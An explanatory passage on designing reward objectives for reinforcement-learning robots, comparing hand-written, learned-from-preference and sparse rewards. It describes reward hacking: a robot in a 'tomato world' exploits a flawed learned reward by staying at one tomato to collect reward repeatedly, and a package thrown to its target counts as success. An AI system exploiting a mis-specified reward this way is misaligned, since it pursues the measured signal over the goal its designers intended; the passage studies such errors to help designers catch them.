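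An objective can be readable and still be hard to understand. A list of weights doesn't show how much influence each component has, and a reader can easily miss what the list leaves out. Hand-written rewards also did worse than both automated systems in Lee and colleagues' experiments, especially on the humanoid tasks, which require many movements in the right order.

Learned objectives can draw on thousands of judgements, including judgements about qualities that people recognise but can't define, but their errors are harder to find. In the tomato world, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues examined a reward function learned entirely from 1,800 preferences. The preferred trajectories always visited more squares with tomatoes, so the learned function rewarded the robot every time it entered such a square. The true reward function counted only the first visit to each one. The trained robot stayed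 at a single tomato and collected the reward repeatedly. A reader could have noticed that the words "first visit" were missing from a written rule, but the error in the neural network became visible only when the robot misbehaved.

A sparse task metric avoids both problems when a system can learn from it, because it has no weights to tune and needs no preferences. Designers may add shaping they don't need, as most did in Hungry Thirsty, so the metric is worth trying first. Often the metric alone isn't enough. On Lee and colleagues' arm tasks, training on only the success test succeeded in 17% of runs, compared with 74% for the hand-written dense rewards. The metric can also omit part of the goal, since throwing the package to its target counts as a success.

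A repaired reward combines the original written formula, which is still readable, with a learned correction, which is a neural network. A designer could list the moves with the largest corrections and look for a common feature, such as driving in circles. That might reveal a missing term to add to the formula.
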